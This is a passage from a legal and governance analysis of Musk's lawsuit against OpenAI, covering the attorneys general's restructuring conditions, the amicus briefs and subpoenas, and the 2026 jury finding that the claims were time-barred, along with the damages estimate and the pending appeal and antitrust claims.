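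This answers *Pinkert* well enough. But Musk's agreements described his contributions to the intermediaries as "unconditional and irrevocable", so any condition must have attached when the money moved on to OpenAI. The judge did not explain how a condition could attach then, when someone else owned the money.

Her ruling has limited weight outside this case. A federal trial judge's decision binds the parties, but other judges, even in the same court, can reach a different conclusion. The question was also one of California law, on which the California Supreme Court has the last word, and a federal judge can only predict what that court would hold. Lawyers for other donors can cite the ruling as a careful argument in their favour, but not as settled law. The outcome of the trial did not depend on the ruling, because Musk lost on the ground that he had sued too late.

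### The attorneys general

Musk had first tried to sue in the name of the state of California, whose attorney general can allow a private person, called a relator, to do so. He and Zilis applied, but the attorney general's office refused on 14 April 2025, as OpenAI told the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). According to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025), the office said that Musk had not shown how his suit would benefit the public and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for himself. Musk had led a bid for those assets two months earlier, and his lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid.

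The refusal letter, quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), stated that a relator generally "has no personal stake in the relief sought". This is compatible with the judge's later ruling, because a relator acts for the state and should want nothing for himself, whereas a donor who sues in his own name needs a personal interest. Musk asked the office to reconsider, and in June it told him that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" (MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025)).

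Both states were meanwhile examining OpenAI's plans. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to advise her. In December 2024 Meta, another competitor, wrote to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, that start-ups would copy OpenAI and enjoy a charity's tax advantages until they made money, according to The Markup (2025). In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

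Under OpenAI's original plan, the nonprofit would have held shares in the business but no longer controlled it. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, and investors would hold ordinary shares in place of capped ones. Altman wrote to employees that the cap had made sense when one company might have dominated the field, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI said it had changed its mind after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general, and Jennings credited her own and Bonta's "engagement and prompting". Neither OpenAI nor Jennings credited Musk in these statements, although the judge had let his charitable trust claim go ahead four days earlier. The attorneys general had leverage of their own, since OpenAI had to finish the restructuring by the end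 of the year to secure a $40 billion funding round.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring to go ahead in late October 2025, on conditions. California signed its agreement with OpenAI on 27 October, and Delaware announced the next day that it would not object. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the directors of the business, and it can also remove them. The business has the same mission as the nonprofit and needs the nonprofit's written approval to change that mission, sell important assets or issue other shares with the right to vote on directors.

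The conditions are stricter on safety and security, where the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit and can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the business, but he may observe its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

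California's agreement with OpenAI also provides for continued oversight. OpenAI must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a loss of its power to appoint directors or a move out of the state. He may hire experts to review such plans at the nonprofit's expense, and OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter. A court in San Francisco would settle any dispute over the agreement. The agreement expressly leaves other lawsuits unaffected, so it did not settle Musk's claims.

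At closing, the Foundation owned 26 per cent of the business, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. In exchange, the Foundation gave up its claim to profits above the investors' caps.

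### Are the conditions strong enough?

Critics doubted that the Foundation would be independent of the business it controls. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), a report by the news organisation CalMatters, described important unanswered questions about the safeguards, and OpenAI did not respond to its request for details. The concern arose from the overlap between the two boards. At closing, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all except Kolter also sat on the board of the business, so seven of the eight were overseeing a board they belonged to. One of the seven must leave the business's board within a year. OpenAI said that sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance", and California required the shared directors to take annual training on their duties to each board.

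Another objection was that nobody could enforce the mission under the new plan. After the May announcement, Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, told the attorneys general that the existing structure put the mission above all commercial interests and that they could enforce this in court. It argued that the new plan would create no such obligation by default. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta on 15 May, accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its commitment to its founding principles. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, a critical post about that letter, replied that the nonprofit would keep the right to dismiss directors but lose direct ownership and day-to-day control.

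The October conditions met part of this objection. In its November *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the Not For Private Gain campaign counted 20 concessions and called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission. It considered the rule on safety decisions the most important concession. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, stressed in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit remained in control and now had "a direct path to major resources". Jennings said the company had accepted a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security".

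The conditions are much stronger on safety than on anything else. When the directors decide what to charge, whom to serve or how much research to publish, they may weigh the shareholders' interests unless safety is involved. The nonprofit keeps control only as long as it holds its special shares, and the agreement lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to keep them. California is entitled to notice of the main changes, but the agreement does not give it an explicit veto. To block a change, its attorney general would have to rely on his general powers over charities, which he expressly reserved. Enforcement therefore depends largely on whether future attorneys general are willing to use those powers.

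Both sides in the lawsuit kept appealing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On 6 April 2026, three weeks before the trial, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, asked them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026)).

### The amicus briefs and the subpoenas

Groups with no right to sue could still ask to file an amicus brief. Encode, a youth-led organisation that campaigns for safe AI, did so in December 2024 to support an injunction against the restructuring. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) argued that OpenAI's directors owed a legal duty to humanity, and that this duty would disappear if a public benefit corporation took control. Under Delaware law, directors of such a company owe no duty to the people it is meant to benefit.

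Encode gave two examples of what the public would lose. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence, and to help that project instead. Encode asked how a company that had to seek returns for investors could legally do that. It also quoted a 2022 message in which Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety". Finally, Encode argued that control over such a technology is itself a charitable asset, and that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing it. Encode (2024) announced that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI researcher, was among the brief's supporters.

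The October conditions address the argument about control and keep the charter as a statement of the company's principles. California's agreement does not mention a power to cancel equity.

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig to file their own brief (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025). They opposed OpenAI's attempt to have the case dismissed. They wrote that giving up the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission" (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025). They also argued, according to MLex's summary, that it would betray the employees and donors who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments (*Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit*, 2025).

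The court accepted Encode's brief but refused the employees'. A forum post, *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, quotes the judge's explanation that the employees' brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so new evidence is of little use. Encode had filed at a better time, when the judge was considering an injunction and had to weigh the public interest. Even so, the harm Gonzalez Rogers described when she refused the injunction was to public money, while Encode's main concern was safety. On 5 May 2025, four days after the employees' request was denied, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, which was much of what they wanted.

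In 2025 OpenAI also used the lawsuit to subpoena several nonprofits that had opposed the restructuring, including Encode and The Midas Project, a small watchdog group. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had talked to about the restructuring. Kwon replied that Encode had supported Musk in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were working with him. Calvin and Johnston denied that Musk funded them. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about funding, but demanding a critic's conversations with legislators and journalists goes well beyond that.

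### Should donors be able to sue?

Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, opposed the kind of donor control Musk wanted. She told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor cannot control a nonprofit's decision to become a for-profit, just as parents cannot decide whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. On this view, donors who care about a condition should put it in writing, and a charity should be able to assume that there are no unwritten conditions. Another concern, raised in *Holt*, is that lawsuits can harass a charity and use up its money.

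The third *Restatement* took the other side, arguing that donor suits protect the "reasonable expectations of settlors and the donor public" and improve the enforcement of charitable trusts. Traynor's remark in *Holt* also supports this view, and the majority of that court saw no reason why private suits should not supplement the Attorney General's work. People may also give more readily if they can enforce the terms of their gifts.

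Tewari's argument is the more persuasive one when a donor relies on emails and recollection, as Musk did, especially if the donor also runs a competitor. It is less persuasive when the terms are clear and the attorney general does nothing, because a donor like the one in *L.B.* would then have no remedy. The attorneys general overseeing OpenAI did act, and the conditions they obtained did more to preserve the nonprofit's control than any order Musk won in court.

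## The 2026 trial: did Musk sue too late?

Musk could lose if he had waited too long to sue, regardless of what OpenAI had promised. California law gave him three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Finet's *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*. Under the state's discovery rule, that time starts when the plaintiff knew or should have known of the wrong, which may be years after it happened. Musk filed the federal suit on 5 August 2024, so his charitable trust claim was too late if he knew or should have known of the wrong before August 2021. The cutoff for his unjust enrichment claim was August 2022.

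### What Musk knew, and when

OpenAI first invoked the filing deadline against the fraud and unjust enrichment claims, when it asked for summary judgment. It argued that Musk had known enough for the time limit to start running in 2017, when by his own testimony he began to suspect that he was being "swindled", or at the latest in 2019. By then Altman had sent him the draft terms for the for-profit arm (August 2018), OpenAI had announced the new company (March 2019), and Microsoft had announced its first $1 billion investment (July 2019). On unjust enrichment, OpenAI argued more simply that even a three-year limit counted from Musk's last payment, on 14 September 2020, would have run out eleven months before he sued.

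Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and in secret. He called its public statements "bare bones" and the cap on investors' profits "illusory", and said OpenAI had hidden how much of its staff and intellectual property had left the nonprofit. He said he discovered the full extent of the change only in 2023, when OpenAI announced Microsoft's $10 billion investment.

In her January 2026 ruling, which FindLaw published, Gonzalez Rogers left it to a trial to decide whether Musk had sued too late. When a claimant learned of a fraud is a question of fact. Quoting an earlier case, she wrote that a defendant who wants a judge to settle that question without a trial has an "extremely difficult burden". Musk's suspicion in 2017 did not prove that he knew he could not rely on Altman and Brockman, since they had reassured him and he had kept paying OpenAI's rent. Each side also had a plausible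 account of what OpenAI had told him in 2019.

In September 2020, Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and Musk posted that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was captured by Microsoft. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers asked him why he had not sued then. He replied that Altman had reassured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. He said he had not sued in 2019 because a company with capped returns was compatible with a nonprofit's purpose. According to Finet, he now dated his discovery to 2022, when he heard that Microsoft planned to invest $10 billion and concluded that it would not invest so much without expecting a large return. The change from 2023 to 2022 could matter only to the unjust enrichment claim, and only if he had heard of the plan before August 2022.

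The 2020 post is the strongest evidence against Musk. He wrote it eleven months before the earlier of the two cut-off dates, and complained in it that OpenAI was no longer open and that a business had taken control of it, both of which he later sued over. His lawyers would have struggled to play the post down because they had used it themselves, along with anxious notes that Microsoft's executives made a few weeks later, to show that Microsoft knew of the alleged breach. The events of 2017 to 2019 are more ambiguous.

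Altman's reassurance is Musk's best answer, but it doesn't fully meet the legal test, which also covers what a claimant *should* have discovered. Someone who believes that Microsoft has captured his charity has reason to investigate, and Musk was well placed to ask. Gonzalez Rogers noted that people close to Musk had received information about OpenAI's plans, and Zilis, his employee, sat on OpenAI's board until March 2023.

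### The testimony

The trial began on 27 April 2026, with a jury of six women and three men. The jurors heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. A month before the trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had settled much of what they could hear in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). OpenAI's witnesses could say that they had negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over the restructuring, but not that both had let it go ahead. Gonzalez Rogers allowed questions about xAI because Musk's credibility and financial interests were at issue.

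The judge also allowed questions about Musk's relationship with Zilis, which his lawyer had described as "at times a romantic relationship". Zilis had been Musk's go-between in 2017, so the relationship was relevant to whether the jury should believe her. OpenAI could ask about Musk's trip to the Burning Man festival that year, since it might show how much attention he was paying to the negotiations. It could not ask about ketamine, because it had no other evidence that he had used the drug.

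Musk's witnesses tried to show that the founders had stopped running OpenAI like a charity. David Schizer, one of Musk's experts, testified that people at nonprofits customarily accept less than they could earn elsewhere. Brockman had written a private note about reaching $1 billion, but he told the jury that the mission was his first priority.

OpenAI's witnesses focused on Musk's ambitions. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever testified that the 2017 talks stalled over his demand to control the proposed company, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (2026). They said no one person should be able to control artificial general intelligence. The jury also heard that Musk had called a young safety researcher a "jackass" at a staff meeting after the researcher warned him that racing to build such a system could be unsafe. In her closing argument,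 OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said Musk had attached no conditions to his money and so "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk missed the closing arguments because he was in China with President Trump.

The jury heard little about the largest of the dangers that Musk said had led him to found OpenAI. Musk called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years, as an expert on safety. OpenAI tried to exclude Russell entirely, but Gonzalez Rogers let him testify that AI is a transformative technology, that it carries serious risks unless people learn to control it better, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway. She ruled that these opinions could help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments by pursuing profit.

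She excluded his fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic. Russell had supported it with other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction, which Musk's lawyers conceded he did not adopt as his own. An expert may not simply repeat what others have said, and she thought the figures would prejudice the jury far more than inform it. Her reasoning is sound for the estimates but less obviously so for the general opinion, although the jury could decide what Altman had promised Musk without knowing how likely extinction is.

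### The dispute over Altman's honesty

Musk's case depended heavily on whether the jury believed him or Altman, and his lawyers emphasized Altman's five-day removal in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed him for not being "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever was then a director. In an October 2025 deposition for the lawsuit, he described a 52-page memo he had written for the board's independent directors before the dismissal. In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another.

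The memo was mostly second-hand. Sutskever testified that most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of her accounts with the people they concerned. A few days after Altman's dismissal, he publicly expressed regret for his part in it and joined employees in calling for Altman's return. Even so, Sutskever was a co-founder who had worked with Altman for eight years, and he was not an ally of Musk, whose bid for control he had opposed in 2017.

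Sutskever also testified at the trial, and the board's failed attempt to remove Altman took up a good part of the three weeks. The judge limited the evidence each side could present about it. Musk's lawyers could not use a *Wall Street Journal* article about the dismissal, or testimony that quoted it, because none of the witnesses had written it. They could use testimony by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, about an article the two had written in *The Economist*. OpenAI could tell the jury only that it had consulted lawyers, not that the law firm WilmerHale had investigated the dismissal or what the firm had found.

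Altman's conduct towards his board in 2023 is weak evidence of what he promised Musk in 2017. It is more relevant to the deadline for suing, since Musk said he had not sued in 2020 because he believed Altman. But a jury could think Altman untrustworthy and still find that Musk had stopped trusting him years before he sued. The verdict contains no finding on Altman's honesty.

### How Musk arrived at $134 billion

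The judge reserved the main financial questions for herself, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). Musk sought disgorgement, a remedy that requires wrongdoers to give up what they gained rather than repay what the claimant lost. His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, assumed the defendants were liable and calculated how much of their gain they owed Musk.

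Wazzan first estimated that Musk was responsible for 50 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's value. He based this range on Musk's share of the funding OpenAI received before Musk left in 2018, the stake the founders proposed for him in a 2017 table of shareholdings, his stake in xAI, and his non-financial contributions. Wazzan then applied the range to the defendants' gains. In January 2026, Musk's lawyers gave the results as $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion for OpenAI and $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion for Microsoft. The two upper figures total $134.5 billion.

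If the lower figures correspond to 50 per cent and the upper ones to 75 per cent, Wazzan was dividing about $131 billion to $146 billion for OpenAI and $27 billion to $33 billion for Microsoft. The OpenAI amount is close to the $130 billion at which OpenAI valued its nonprofit's stake in October 2025, and far below the whole company's value of about $500 billion.

OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to exclude these estimates. They argued that Wazzan had followed no accepted method, had picked convenient factors, and had not shown that any particular gift caused any particular gain. They also accused him of double counting, because he assumed that Microsoft's stake should go back to the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers refused in *Pretrial Order No. 2*. She wrote that the issue was whether Wazzan's method was too unreliable for a jury to hear, not whether she agreed with him. She reasoned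 that the facts were unusual, start-ups are hard to value, and he had explained why each factor mattered. OpenAI could attack his choice of factors in cross-examination, and she could deal with any double counting after the trial.

Microsoft also objected that Wazzan had not separated its own wrongdoing from OpenAI's. The judge rejected this objection too, because someone who aids and abets a wrong is liable for the wrong itself. She relied on a California case in which investors who had helped a company's founders breach their duties had to give up the profit on their shares.

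Her ruling applied a low standard, that of admissibility, and the estimate is hard to defend. Its upper figure is about 3,500 times the $38 million that Musk gave. His donations made up less than 30 per cent of what OpenAI received from donors between 2016 and 2020. His share is larger if the count stops in 2018, but the estimate still depends heavily on the other factors. The 2017 table records a proposal from a failed negotiation. His stake in xAI shows how much he can keep of a company that he founds and controls, but at OpenAI he was a donor with no shares.

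Musk wanted the money to go to OpenAI's charity, which weakens the objection that he was claiming a shareholder's reward for a donation, but not the objection to the arithmetic. The charity would also have gained less than the headline figure. It owns 26 per cent of the business, so its shares would have lost value equal to about a quarter of anything the business paid.

He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to dismantle the for-profit company. Gonzalez Rogers began the hearing on remedies without waiting for the verdict. During the hearing, at 10:23 a.m. on 18 May, her courtroom deputy handed her a note saying that the jury had finished deliberating, after less than two hours.

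### The verdict

Chakraborty describes the completed verdict form in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. The first question was whether the statute of limitations barred the charitable trust claim against Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation. The jurors unanimously answered yes. The form then directed them to the third question, which was whether the statute also barred the unjust enrichment claim against those three and OpenAI's business. They answered yes again, and the instructions told them to skip the rest of the form.

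They therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether the defendants had enriched themselves unjustly. They also did not decide two other defences, laches (an unreasonable delay that harms the defendant) and "unclean hands" (which bars a claimant who has behaved badly in the same matter). OpenAI based the unclean hands defence on Musk's efforts to hire away its staff for a rival AI business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

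The jury did not consider what Microsoft knew either. Musk accused Microsoft only of helping with OpenAI's alleged breach, so once he could no longer sue over the breach, that claim failed too.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict immediately. "I think that there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said. Because the jury was advisory, the finding is legally the judge's own, and Law360 reported that she would also issue a written ruling.

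Musk wrote in a post that the result was a "calendar technicality" and that neither the judge nor the jury had ruled on the merits (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, 2026). He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and said the decision set a precedent for looting charities.

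Musk is right that nobody ruled on the merits, but time limits exist for good reasons, and most of them applied here. Memories fade, and because Musk had no written terms, his case rested partly on what people remembered of conversations nine or ten years earlier. People also need to know when they can rely on an arrangement. After 2019, investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI's for-profit arm and employees took shares in it, while Musk, a donor who had publicly called the company captured, had not yet sued. The discovery rule already protects claimants who could not have known that they had been wronged, and the jury found that Musk was not one of them.

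The charge against the judge is even weaker, because four months earlier she had refused to dismiss Musk's claims as filed too late. The verdict also doesn't allow people to loot charities, since a donor who sues in time can still bring the same claim.

### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, said there were strong grounds for an appeal. He told reporters he expected to ask the judge to enter final judgment early on some of the claims, so that Musk could appeal without waiting for the rest of the case. Normally, a party can appeal only after the trial court has resolved every claim.

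Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the deadline depended on a question of fact, Fortune reported. Appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only when they are clearly wrong, and the 2020 post alone was enough to make this finding reasonable. Musk would have a better chance if he could show a mistake of law, for example in what the judge told the jury about when the time limit starts to run. It is not clear whether he has filed the appeal or on what grounds.

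Phase two is still unresolved. It covers nine claims by Musk and xAI, seven under federal and state competition law and the other two for unfair competition and false advertising. It also covers OpenAI's two counterclaims, over Musk's bid and his alleged harassment. On the day of the verdict, the judge said the trial had shown "a lot of competition in this particular industry", which Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, took as a bad sign for Musk. The remark is most damaging to his monopolisation claims. Competition in the industry is a weaker defence against the claim that OpenAI told investors not to fund its rivals, but that claim has little support.

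On 1 July 2026 MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims, the counterclaims and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment". That wording could include the claims tried in May if Gonzalez Rogers had not yet entered final judgment on them.

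Nine days later, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had won an order that could lead to the court considering his antitrust claims. They doubted the claims would get far, given the judge's scepticism and the defence Microsoft had presented at trial. It remains uncertain whether the mediation has produced a settlement and whether phase two will ever reach a jury.
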